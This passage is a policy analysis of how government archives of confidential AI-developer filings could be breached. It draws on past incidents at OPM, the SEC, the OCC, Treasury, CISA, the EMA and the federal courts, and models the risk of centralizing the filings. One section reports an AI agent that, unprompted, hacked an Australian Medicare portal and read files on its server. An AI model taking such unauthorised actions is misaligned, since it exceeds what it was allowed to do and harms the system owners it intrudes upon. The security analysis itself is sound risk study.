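The best-known consequence involved people whose files OPM did not hold. The CIA vetted its own staff and kept the results itself, which protected the contents of its officers' files. But some officers worked in American embassies under cover as State Department employees, and a foreign service with a list of embassy staff could suspect anyone missing from OPM's records of being a spy. Krebs on Security, citing a *Washington Post* report from September 2015, says that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the American embassy in Beijing mainly for this reason.

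An AI repository could have the same kind of gap. Suppose an agency holds quarterly filings from every leading developer except one, because officials read that company's reports only on classified systems. A thief who noticed the missing filings might reasonably guess from their absence that the company was doing secret work for the government.

The overall damage is hard to judge. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel to the National Security Agency, called the data "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", but Inverse also quotes him as saying it did not mean the end of American human intelligence. According to *The final word on the OPM breach?* (Robinson, 2016), the committee's staff predicted that the breach would harm counter-intelligence for at least a generation. Their report also said that the damage to the intelligence agencies "will never be truly known", according to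 the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*.

If nobody can know the damage, any estimate of how long it will last is partly a guess. This estimate is plausible, though, because fingerprints do not change and an official who was 30 in 2015 could still be working in 2045.

The committee's Democrats did not accept the whole report. They put more emphasis on the contractors and said that hackers had stolen some of the records directly from contractors, according to Biometric Update. KeyPoint and another vetting contractor, USIS, had both suffered their own breaches. At the second hearing, the committee's senior Democrat complained that USIS had taken seven months to answer his questions and that KeyPoint apparently kept too few logs to show how much it had lost. An agency that gives contractors its files, or the passwords to them, therefore depends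 on the contractors' record-keeping as well as its own.

A source in American intelligence asked Krebs on Security whether intruders who went undetected for so long could have changed records as well as stolen them, for example by granting a clearance to one of their own recruits. Krebs had not heard a good answer. An intruder who could edit an AI repository might remove a damaging sentence from an incident report before any official read it, and the developer would have little reason to check the agency's copy.

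### How traders got company results early

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States file their reports through an SEC system called EDGAR. The SEC publishes most of these reports, so they are secret only for a short time. But a trader who learns in the morning that a company will announce unexpectedly high profits in the afternoon can make a lot of money by buying its shares before the price rises.

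The thieves found unpublished results in "test filings", which companies submit to check that EDGAR will accept a document before they file it for real. A test does not need real figures, but a company has a reason to use its actual announcement, since that is the document it needs the system to accept, and some companies did so. The SEC therefore held unpublished earnings in files that it needed only for testing.

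In a civil complaint, the SEC (2019) alleges that Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian hacker, and others took thousands of these test filings between May and October 2016. According to a summary of the complaint by JD Supra (2019), he began that spring by sending SEC addresses emails that appeared to come from the regulator's own security staff. Some employees opened them, and malware infected several SEC workstations. From there he got into EDGAR, bypassing the controls that should have required a login.

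Officials said that Ieremenko wrote a program to extract companies' earnings reports automatically, according to the Associated Press' *Two charged with hacking SEC computers in trading scheme* (2019). His group passed the stolen information to traders, who used it to trade ahead of about 157 earnings announcements. CyberScoop puts the alleged profit at $4.1 million or more, roughly $26,000 per announcement. That is a modest return for breaking into a national regulator, though each additional theft would have taken little effort because the extraction was automated.

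In 2015, the SEC charged Ieremenko over an alleged scheme to break into three newswires, the services that distribute company press releases, and trade on announcements before they came out. He then turned to EDGAR, according to the SEC (2019). Breaking into thousands of companies one by one would have been impractical, so he twice targeted systems that received many companies' announcements before publication.

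The SEC sued Ieremenko, six traders and two business entities in January 2019. The same day, the Justice Department's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* announced a separate 16-count indictment of Ieremenko and another Ukrainian, Artem Radchenko. The account of the hacking therefore comes from allegations by the SEC and prosecutors rather than from a court's findings.

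Two of the traders, whom the SEC accused of making nearly $2 million, later agreed to pay a combined $425,000 to settle, according to Law360's *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ieremenko et al* (2019).

### What the SEC understood, and when

The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 and fixed the flaw in the test-filing system. It did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen files. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, disclosed the breach in September 2017, about 11 months after the last theft described in the complaint.

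Unlike OPM, which did not know that X2 was in its network, the SEC knew about its break-in but took months to work out what it meant. A technician could easily treat a flaw in a test system as a minor repair, because test systems sound unimportant. Someone also had to ask what companies had uploaded to the system and how an outsider could use that information.

Auditors had criticised the SEC's security too. In July 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the SEC had not fully carried out 11 of the office's earlier recommendations, including ones on checking users' identities, monitoring network activity and encrypting sensitive information in transit. The SEC had completed most of the others, so its record looked considerably better than OPM's. The audit did not trace the EDGAR theft to any of the unfinished work.

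When the charges came out, Steven Peikin, an SEC enforcement official, told reporters that the agency had strengthened its systems and did not believe anyone could get the files in the same way again. This assurance was fairly narrow, since an attacker could try a different method.

### How closely AI filings resemble either archive

These two cases are useful evidence of how thieves get in, what they look for and how long an agency can take to notice. They are not evidence of how likely a theft is, since they are famous because the thieves succeeded. The systems that were breached resemble an AI repository closely in some respects but only weakly in others.

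| | OPM files | EDGAR test filings | AI filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they concern | 21.5 million people | Companies with publicly traded shares | Perhaps 15 developers or fewer |
| How long they stay valuable | Decades | Often hours or days | Weeks to years, depending on the item |
| Who would want them | Foreign intelligence services | Traders | Foreign intelligence services, competitors and perhaps traders |
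| Public access | None needed | The SEC publishes final filings | None needed |
| Need for outside users | Agencies and vetting contractors | Every company that files | A few filers |

The figure of 15 developers is the Commerce Department's upper estimate from 2024. The number under state law may differ, but it is tiny compared with the number of people in OPM's files.

Some material in AI filings stays sensitive for a long time, like OPM's personnel files, and some only briefly, like the earnings announcements in EDGAR. In the Larkfield report, the entry on protecting the weights is the first kind, and the start date of the training run is the second. Very little in a filing would stay useful to a thief for as long as a fingerprint, so the theft of a whole AI repository would probably do damage for less time than the OPM theft. But a thief who kept returning would collect each new quarter's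 report and could learn from the series where every company was heading.

Traders might also want these filings. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded, and news that one of their models had caused a serious accident could lower that company's share price. If the receiving agency learned of the accident before investors did, its incident reports would be valuable for the same reason as EDGAR's test filings. An agency that planned only for spies could overlook this threat. Criminals may have less skill and patience than a foreign intelligence service, but Ieremenko allegedly got into the SEC by sending its staff deceptive emails.

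An archive of AI developer reports would be easier to defend than OPM's files, mainly because it would be much smaller. If 15 companies each filed a summary every quarter, the agency would receive 60 a year, plus a few incident reports. OPM had millions of files that agencies and contractors needed for everyday work. An office with so few documents could keep them on computers with no internet connection and let a handful of people read them in one room. It could also shut the system down for a month if something looked wrong, whereas Archuleta had to consider that a shutdown at OPM might leave retirees unpaid.

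A small collection of reports is also easier to steal unnoticed. X2 took the background investigations over July and August 2014, and moving that much data gives a defender more chances to notice. A thief could send out sixty reports in seconds, in what looks like an ordinary email attachment. An employee could photograph the important pages or remember the figures. An agency that relied on spotting unusual amounts of outgoing data would be unlikely to catch this theft.

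How a thief uses stolen information also affects the chance of discovery. To profit from EDGAR, the traders had to buy and sell shares, which left records that investigators could compare with the dates of the stolen filings. A foreign intelligence service might use a developer's report to adjust its own research budget or choose a different employee to recruit. Neither would point back to the repository, so the agency could lose every filing without finding out.

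EDGAR has to accept documents from every company that files and publish most of them. An AI repository doesn't need to be public-facing in this way, but California's portal is open to the public, so any attacker can at least reach its front page. The risk would be much smaller if the portal only received documents and the agency promptly moved them to a separate system, because an intruder on the website would then find only the most recent submissions.

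The receiving agencies may also end up with test filings of their own. New York opened its portal several weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, so developers have time to try it out. A developer checking whether the portal will accept its first quarterly summary may upload the real draft. The agency could avoid creating an unnoticed archive of drafts by telling developers to use dummy text and automatically deleting test submissions.

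The offices that receive AI filings may resemble OPM most closely in their staffing and their dependence on others. New York's DIGIT is a small, new office inside a large financial regulator. Such an office may well use its parent department's email, servers and administrators, much as OPM kept personnel records in Interior's data centre. It might also give security duties to someone who already has another job, a fault that OPM's auditors found there. Whoever designs the repository should therefore list every administrator and contractor who could open a filing, including those who work for other organisations.

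## Later breaches of regulators' confidential files

Since 2020, intruders have broken into several public bodies that collect confidential documents from companies. Most of these breaches are more like a breach of an AI filings repository than those involving OPM's personnel files or EDGAR's earnings announcements, because the companies had described their own products, finances or security to officials. The most similar case is a breach of the email system at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that supervises national banks.

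### Bank examiners' email

Banks give the OCC's examiners information that they hide from almost everyone else. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks regularly send the OCC accounts of their cybersecurity and assessments of their own vulnerabilities. Banks even send it the contents of National Security Letters, which the government uses to demand records for secret investigations. An AI developer's account of how it guards its model weights would be much like a bank's account of its cybersecurity.

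The intruder controlled a service account, a type normally used by software rather than a person, that had administrator's powers over the OCC's cloud email and could open other people's mailboxes. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said that Microsoft had noticed the account behaving oddly on 11 February 2025 and had traced its logins to a commercial VPN, which hides where a user is. The OCC shut the account down the next day.

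By then the intruder had been reading email for about 21 months. Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg's account of a draft letter to Congress, reports that the intruder accessed more than 100 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails starting in May 2023, though Finextra puts the start in June 2023. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers and supervisors of international banking.

On 26 February, the OCC initially said that the breach affected "a limited number" of accounts and that it had seen no sign of any impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later, it told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". According to Robertson and colleagues, some banks learned how serious the breach was only when Bloomberg reported it in April.

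The investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond cloud email. Banks could also send documents to the OCC through two dedicated systems, BankNet and Large File Transfer, and in April 2025 the agency was having both checked as a precaution. A secure portal does little to protect a bank's report once an examiner downloads it and emails it to colleagues, because an intruder in the email system can then read it there.

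JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, as did Bank of America, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by Banking Dive. Citigroup continued to send it. Robertson and colleagues note that Citigroup was under a consent order, which gave the OCC tighter control over it than over its peers. Banking Dive's source said that the bank had never made a practice of emailing classified information. Both explanations are plausible, and the first suggests that a company already in trouble with its regulator has less freedom to restrict how it shares information.

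Supervision continued because OCC examiners who work inside the banks could still read records there. But David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the agency, saw the banks' refusal as a fundamental breakdown of its authority to examine them. An AI agency would be even less able to withstand such a dispute, since it might supervise only a dozen or so companies. A developer can't lawfully stop filing in California or New York, but it could make its quarterly summaries shorter and vaguer.

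As of April 2025, nobody had publicly identified the intruder.

### Documents on Treasury officials' computers

Treasury, the OCC's parent department, had suffered a separate breach a few months earlier. It used a product from the software company BeyondTrust that let technicians control employees' computers remotely to fix problems. Someone stole a key that BeyondTrust used to secure this service. The US Treasury (2024) said in its letter to the Senate that the thief had used the key to get into employees' workstations and open unclassified documents.

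BeyondTrust alerted Treasury on 8 December 2024. In its letter to the Senate on 30 December, Treasury attributed the break-in to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless", according to Fortune (2025). Treasury told the Senate there was no evidence of continued access, but did not say how long the intruder had had access. Robertson and colleagues say that one of the computers belonged to Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary.

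Journalists reported in January 2025 that the hackers had also got into the office that reviews foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security. Companies that want approval for a deal give this office confidential details of their owners, customers and technology. If the reports are right, a foreign government may have read what American companies told officials about technology those officials wanted to keep out of foreign hands. Treasury did not mention the office in its letter, so this part of the account is less certain than the rest.

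Unclassified documents can still be sensitive. The day after Treasury's letter, lawmakers wrote to Yellen that the department held some of the government's most sensitive information about Americans, including their tax records (Senate Banking Committee, 2024). The AI summaries that companies send to California and New York are also unclassified, so officials may keep them on ordinary office computers, where a supplier's remote-support tool can reach them.

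### Security plans that chemical plants had to file

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend American government networks, and it also collected security plans from chemical plants that terrorists might attack. Its online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, held four kinds of filing:

- surveys of which dangerous chemicals a plant had, how much of each, and in what containers
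- assessments of the plant's weaknesses, including where its security features were
- plans describing its fences, locks, alarms and computer security
- personal details of people who needed access to restricted areas, so that officials could check them for terrorist ties

An attacker could have combined these filings to choose which plants to target and work out how to get in. The filings are the closest existing equivalent to the security questions that the Commerce Department wanted AI developers to answer in 2024.

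The intruder got in through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a commercial gateway for remote access to a network. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a web shell, a small program that accepts commands over the internet, and used it several times over two days. CISA dates the intrusion to 23–26 January 2024. On 26 January, it detected the activity and took the system offline.

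CISA's investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the gateway or copied any filings. CISA had encrypted all the data in the system, and the intruder's kind of access did not expose the keys. Encryption can help considerably in such a case because the intruder controlled a device at the edge of the network but, as far as anyone knows, had no user's password, unlike the intruder at OPM. It would have helped much less if the intruder had collected passwords as plant employees and officials logged in through the gateway, and CISA did advise users to change any password they had also used elsewhere.

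A lack of evidence that files were taken does not prove that they weren't. CISA treated the filings as potentially exposed and warned the companies in a letter dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion (CISA 2024). The press had already reported the intrusion in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

Warning the individuals was harder because CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, so it had to ask the plants to tell them. Collecting less data limits what a thief can steal, but in this case it also left the agency unable to reach the people at risk itself. CISA offered identity protection to everyone whose details a plant had submitted from December 2015 to July 2023, so some of the records were more than eight years old.

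CISA did not say who was responsible. CPO Magazine points out that Chinese state hackers had been exploiting the same Ivanti flaws since that January, which makes them an obvious suspect but doesn't prove they carried out this breach.

### Vaccine submissions and altered emails

Hackers stole and published documents from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union. In December 2020, while the agency was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, they obtained documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application. The companies said the documents had been on an EMA server, in a joint statement quoted in Security Affairs' *EMA*. Moderna confirmed that the hackers had also seen documents from its pre-application discussions with the agency, according to NetSec.news' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*.

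The EMA initially said that intruders had accessed a limited number of company documents. It later found that they had got into a single IT application and had mainly looked for material on Covid-19 medicines and vaccines (EMA). In its updates during the investigation, the EMA did not explain how the intruders got in, how long they stayed or who they were.

Some of the stolen files appeared on hacking forums as early as 31 December. They reportedly included screenshots of emails, EMA reviewers' comments, and Word, PDF and PowerPoint files (Bitdefender). In January the EMA confirmed that companies' documents had leaked. It then announced that the leak also included internal emails from November about evaluating the vaccines, and that the thieves had altered some of them before publication in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines (New Europe).

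A foreign service could also use stolen files to damage an AI developer, or public trust in the agency that oversees it, by releasing a real incident report with one false sentence added. The agency would struggle to prove the forgery without publishing the confidential original. The thieves at the EMA also got comments and emails written by the reviewers rather than by companies. An AI agency will produce similar material whenever an official writes down doubts about a developer's summary, and those notes may be more revealing than the summary.

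The companies do not seem to have withheld anything from the EMA after the breach, and the agency said its timetable for the vaccines had not changed. The companies had a strong reason to keep cooperating because they badly wanted the agency's approval. AI developers get no approval in return for a quarterly summary, so they may behave more like the banks.

### Sealed documents in the federal courts

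Companies give a great deal of confidential information to the US federal courts, although the courts are not a regulator. The courts put most case documents online and seal those the public must not see, including some that contain business secrets. Until 2025, they generally kept sealed and public documents in the same electronic system.

In August 2025 the judiciary announced that it was tightening access to its case management system after "escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" (US Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025)). The announcement did not confirm a theft or name a culprit. The more alarming details come from the press. Bloomberg Government's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* relies partly on unnamed sources, and a courts spokesperson declined to comment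 on it. A source also told Bloomberg Government that the attackers had exploited weaknesses similar to those used in a 2020 intrusion (Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025)). If so, the courts had known about this kind of problem for about five years.

Courts changed their procedures quickly once they took the threat seriously. On 24 July the federal court for southern Florida ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents on paper. At least 14 courts updated their rules in 2025, ten of them between late July and mid-August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases*.

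In September, on instructions from the judiciary's central office, more than 20 courts let lawyers keep uploading sealed documents but stopped anyone from opening them through the online system, a less drastic measure than paper filing (Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025)). The US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (2025) puts a "stub file" in place of each sensitive document, with a message telling readers to ask the court for access.

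An AI agency could easily copy this arrangement by letting developers upload documents but letting nobody read them back online. It would receive few filings, whereas the courts have to serve lawyers in a huge number of cases. The Missouri court takes requests for documents by email. An AI agency that did the same would have to be careful how it answered, because attaching the document to a reply would put a copy back into the kind of system that the OCC's intruder was reading.

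### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, intruded into a government portal. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

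The agent found a way to make the website's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The portal held only non-sensitive statistics (Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*), so the direct damage was probably slight.

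The incident is still a worrying precedent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Nobody appears to have told the agent to break in. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions the company did not intend. If someone at an AI developer asked an agent how much computing power each competitor uses, the best answer might be in a state agency's repository, and an agent that behaved like this one might break in to get it. The agency would then have to defend its portal against the systems it helps to oversee, as well as against spies.

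Australia's own systems did not detect the break-in. The government learned of it from OpenAI, but a foreign intelligence service would not have disclosed it. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but emailed the government only on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed it. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

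OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)). In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and to set up an AI regulator (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). His government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The government failed to notice the break-in, and its response may include building another repository of AI filings.

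### How the intruders got in and what they reached

| Breach | Way in | Length of access | What the intruder reached | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, 2020 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Company documents and internal email | Not named by the EMA |
| CISA, January 2024 | Supplier's product: Ivanti gateway | Up to four days | The gateway only, as far as CISA could tell | Not named by CISA |
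| Treasury, December 2024 | Supplier's product: stolen BeyondTrust key | Not disclosed | Documents on workstations | Chinese state-sponsored hackers, according to Treasury |
| OCC, 2023–2025 | Administrative account in cloud email | About 21 months | Emails and attachments | Unknown as of April 2025 |
| Federal courts, 2025 | Online filing system | Years, according to press reports | Sealed files in the main system, according to press reports | Russian hackers, according to press reports |
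| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | Flaw in a public portal | Early one morning | Program files, settings and a list of files | OpenAI's agent |

Intruders got in through a supplier's product in two cases, an online portal or filing system in two, and an email account in one. The email case also involved outside companies, since Microsoft hosted the OCC's mailboxes and a contractor managed them.

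The confidential documents seldom leaked from the main database. Everything known to have leaked from the OCC and Treasury came from copies in mailboxes and on workstations, and at least some of what the EMA lost was email. CISA's encrypted database apparently did not leak. Only the courts reportedly lost confidential documents from their main system, which the public also used. An agency that spent its whole security budget on its main database would therefore leave mailboxes and workstations, the likelier targets, exposed.

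Agencies also relied heavily on outsiders to tell them about break-ins. BeyondTrust alerted Treasury, Microsoft alerted the OCC, and OpenAI alerted Services Australia. An AI agency that kept its filings on computers with no internet connection would have shut out most of these intruders, but it would have to monitor those computers without help from suppliers.

Six breaches are known from about six years, or one a year, but a breach rate can't be calculated because nobody has counted the comparable repositories that intruders never breached. If there were 60 comparable repositories in all, each would have roughly a 1 in 60 chance of a known breach in a given year. With 600, the chance would be 1 in 600. Undetected thefts, which nobody can count, would push the true rate up. Some detected breaches may also stay secret. The OCC, CISA and Treasury all cited a federal law on reporting security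 incidents when they disclosed their breaches, and that law does not bind the state offices that receive AI filings.

The same problem may distort the pattern in the table. Suppliers monitor their own products and sometimes catch intruders in them, so breaches through those products are more likely to become known. None of the six cases involved an employee who stole documents for a foreign service. Such thefts may be rare, or they may go undetected because a supplier such as Microsoft would not notice an employee photographing a few pages at a desk.

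## Whether collecting the reports in one place raises the risk

A foreign intelligence service that wants to know what five AI developers are doing can break into all five. If the five file reports with one agency, the service can break into that agency instead. This "honeypot" argument is a good reason to leave the information with the developers, but not to spread copies of the same filings among several agencies.

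### What a thief gains from a shared archive

If the reports are kept in one place, an intelligence service can get every developer's filings with a single intrusion. It needs to find only one way in and avoid only one set of alarms.

The filings are also more useful to a thief as a full set, because comparing them shows which company is ahead and which is most worth robbing next. Officials collect the filings partly to make the same comparison, so an agency can't easily keep a thief from making it without making its own work harder.

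A richer target should also attract more effort. Ieremenko, the hacker in the EDGAR case, allegedly chose such targets twice. He is only one criminal, but intelligence services probably also consider how much they could get from a target.

An agency's access to developers' secrets may attract attackers even if the agency never misuses it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a paper about using chips to monitor AI development, argues that a monitoring agency's powers "would likely make it a target for malicious actors". It adds that fear of leaks could itself do harm, because developers who doubt that their secrets are safe may speed up to stay ahead of potential thieves. This reaction seems unlikely for a two-page summary of risks, but more plausible for a filing that reveals the date of a company's next big training run.

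### What the comments of 2024 asked for

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked how it should store the answers it planned to collect from developers. Three business groups submitted comments in response on 11 October 2024.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, had the most to say about security. It pointed to "recent breaches affecting government-held information" and asked the Bureau to keep the answers in an isolated environment that would make it hard to copy data out. It particularly disliked email. People often encrypt an attachment and send the password in a second email, but an intruder in the inbox can read both. At the time, an intruder was reading bank examiners' email at the OCC without the agency's knowledge.

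SIIA suggested a portal like the one software suppliers use to vouch for their security to CISA, but intruders had reached the gateway of another CISA system that January.

CCIA, an association of computer and internet companies, made similar requests in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). It asked that the rule spell out the Bureau's security procedures, and that the Bureau limit what it collected and find a safer method than email. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) devoted two sentences to the subject, asking the Bureau to keep "highly sensitive information" confidential and secure. All three groups also warned that outsiders could obtain the reports through public-records requests.

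None of the three groups argued that holding every company's answers in one place was itself the danger. They would apparently have accepted a central archive with better security and fewer reports. They wanted companies to report once or twice a year instead of quarterly, mainly because they thought the Bureau's estimate of about 333 hours of work per company per year was too low. Fewer reports would also leave less to steal, but the groups did not make that argument.

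The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected mainly to using computing power as the trigger for reporting. It did not mention theft of the reports, and it counted knowledge of the industry's potential vulnerabilities among the benefits of the reporting.

Supporters of the rule made proposals that would have affected the risk in opposite directions. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed quarterly reports and suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for much more material, including the raw inputs and outputs of red-team tests and a registry of large collections of AI chips. Officials could then check a company's conclusions,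 but a thief would get the exact prompts that had made a model misbehave. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a larger role for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies, so more people might hold copies, depending on the details.

Researchers came closer to making the honeypot argument than the business groups did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that official demands for information could open new routes for attackers. It also points out that only a select group of employees may know some of the details regulators want, so a filing could expose information a company keeps from most of its staff. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list two relevant obstacles to reporting: malicious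 actors could intercept the reports, and the recipients might lack the capacity to protect them. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer.

AI companies also feared that their trade secrets would leak through poor security outside their own organisations. This fear gave them a reason not to share test results with the government.

The word "honeypot" was rare in this debate. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI panic is building the ultimate honeypot* (2026) uses it in the headline, but is about mandatory disclosures by company boards and liability for software supply chains, not filings to AI regulators.

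### Whether other government secrets are a reassuring precedent

Governments already hold secrets about nuclear weapons, new drugs and banks, so a few dozen AI filings may seem a small addition. In a related argument, Kolt and colleagues say that officials who oversee AI need information comparable to what other regulators get. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new financial products.

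These precedents show that governments often consider such information worth the risk of holding, but not that it is safe. Since 2020, intruders have read confidential documents at a drug regulator, the EMA, and a bank regulator, the OCC. Nuclear weapons secrets are probably better protected, because governments classify them, vet the people who see them and keep them off ordinary networks. An agency that cited the nuclear precedent would need to adopt the same protections.

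### Whether summaries are too thin to matter

Supporters of reporting can also point out that the American state filings are summaries and contain no model weights or code, so someone who stole every summary in California could not use them to run a model. This is probably the best reason not to be alarmed by today's repositories.

But this reassurance depends on what the agency asks for. The Commerce Department's questions would have covered how each company guarded its weights. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers tell governments about the architecture and training techniques of upcoming models. Their examples for cybersecurity include known vulnerabilities in the software used to build a model and the physical locations of the data centres that train it. Much of this information would help someone steal weights or code, even though it includes neither. An agency that finds its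 summaries uninformative will be tempted to ask for more of it, which would raise the risk even if the law's basic design stayed the same.

### The arithmetic of one archive

In an invented example, five developers each keep one filing, and each filing has an independent 10% chance of being stolen in a given year. The expected loss is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 filings a year. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

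If one repository holds all five filings and also has a 10% chance of a breach, the expected loss is still 0.5 filings. The chance of losing any filings falls from 41% to 10%, but the chance of losing all five rises from 0.001% to 10%.

Collecting the reports in one place therefore makes theft rarer by itself, but each theft exposes more of them. A government might reasonably object to this, since losing every report at once could be a strategic disaster. But to show that the repository also raises the average loss, one would have to identify another difference between storing the reports together and storing them separately.

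| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate filings, 10% each | 0.5 filings | 41% | 0.001% |
| One repository, 10% | 0.5 filings | 10% | 10% |
| One repository, 20% because it attracts more effort | 1 filing | 20% | 20% |
| Five separate filings, 10% each, with a shared supplier | 0.5 filings | 27.5% | 5% |

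The attacker's effort is one such difference. If the repository, as the richer target, attracts enough extra effort to double the chance of a breach to 20%, the expected loss doubles too. The equal averages also assume that the attacker targets all five developers every year. An intelligence service that can make only one serious attempt a year would expect to get 0.1 filings by attacking a developer and 0.5 by attacking the repository with the same effort. This probably matters more for small services than for the largest, which can run many operations at once.

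The defender can also concentrate effort. A government can guard and monitor one small archive better than five. If that cut the chance of a breach to 5%, the expected loss would fall to 0.25 filings, half the loss from separate storage.

A single repository increases the thief's expected gain because whoever breaches it can compare companies' filings. Suppose each stolen filing is worth one point to the thief, and each pair that the thief can compare is worth another 0.3 points. Five filings make ten pairs, so the full set is worth 8 points. With separate storage, the thief can expect 0.53 points a year, nearly all of it from single filings, because stealing two is unlikely. With one repository that has a 10% chance of being breached each year, the thief can expect 0.8. The agency would have to cut that chance to about 6.6% to bring the expected gain down to 0.53.

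Separate storage offers less protection, however, when developers share suppliers. Suppose all five developers use the same remote-access product, and there is a 5% chance each year that someone breaks into it and takes all five filings. Other weaknesses bring each developer's total chance of losing its filing to 10%, as before. The chance of losing all five is then about 5%, instead of the 0.001% it would be if the thefts were independent.

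### The developers keep the originals

In practice, the repository holds an extra copy of each report. A company that files a report keeps its own version and the internal documents behind it, so a thief can steal from either place. The arithmetic so far applies only if the repository replaces the developers' own files.

If a developer has a 10% chance of losing a filing and the agency has an independent 10% chance of losing its copy, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. For five developers, the agency's copies nearly double the expected loss, from 0.5 filings to 0.95. They also raise the chance of losing all five filings at once from negligible to about 10%.

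This weakens another reply to the honeypot argument, that an agency may be better defended than a developer, though the claim itself is plausible. Developers are already major targets, and the head of Anthropic has publicly named Chinese industrial espionage as a primary concern, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025). The article also describes an attack that can reconstruct a small AI model's design from its hardware's power use. A developer has to keep its models running and its researchers connected, whereas an agency could keep its few documents offline.

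But the agency's better security protects only the agency's copy. If the agency's chance of a breach were just 2%, the expected loss would be 0.59 filings, still more than the 0.5 without an agency. Good security can make the added risk small but not negative.

The added risk is also smaller when the developers are badly defended. If an agency had a 10% chance of losing each filing, it would add nine percentage points to the chance of theft when the developer's own chance of losing the filing was 10%, but only five when the developer's chance was 50%. A spy already inside a company can read much fuller documents than the filing, so the agency's copy of that company's report would offer little more, though the other companies' reports would still be worth stealing.

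Reporting could lower the total risk if it led the developers to improve their own security. The Commerce Department had a similar aim. It said in the Federal Register that the reports would help it judge whether the defence industry needed investment, partly to make sure that safeguards against the theft of powerful models were adequate. If an agency with a 2% chance of a breach used its filings to get each developer's chance down from 10% to 8%, the expected loss would be about 0.49 filings, slightly less than with no agency. The larger benefit would be that the companies' weights and research also became harder to steal. The agency would get neither benefit if it collected descriptions of security and did nothing with them.

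### Several agencies with much the same filings

From January 2027, at least four public bodies will receive filings, often from the same companies, so the reports will not all be held in a single archive. If each body has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%.

Suppose four agencies hold identical filings and each has an independent 5% chance of being breached. Any one breach would expose everything, so the overall risk is 18.5%. Moving the filings to a single agency with a 5% chance of a breach would cut the risk to 5%. Even if that agency attracted far more attackers, it would be safer unless its chance of a breach rose above 18.5%. Dispersal protects information only when each agency holds something different, because each extra copy gives a thief another place to steal the same information.

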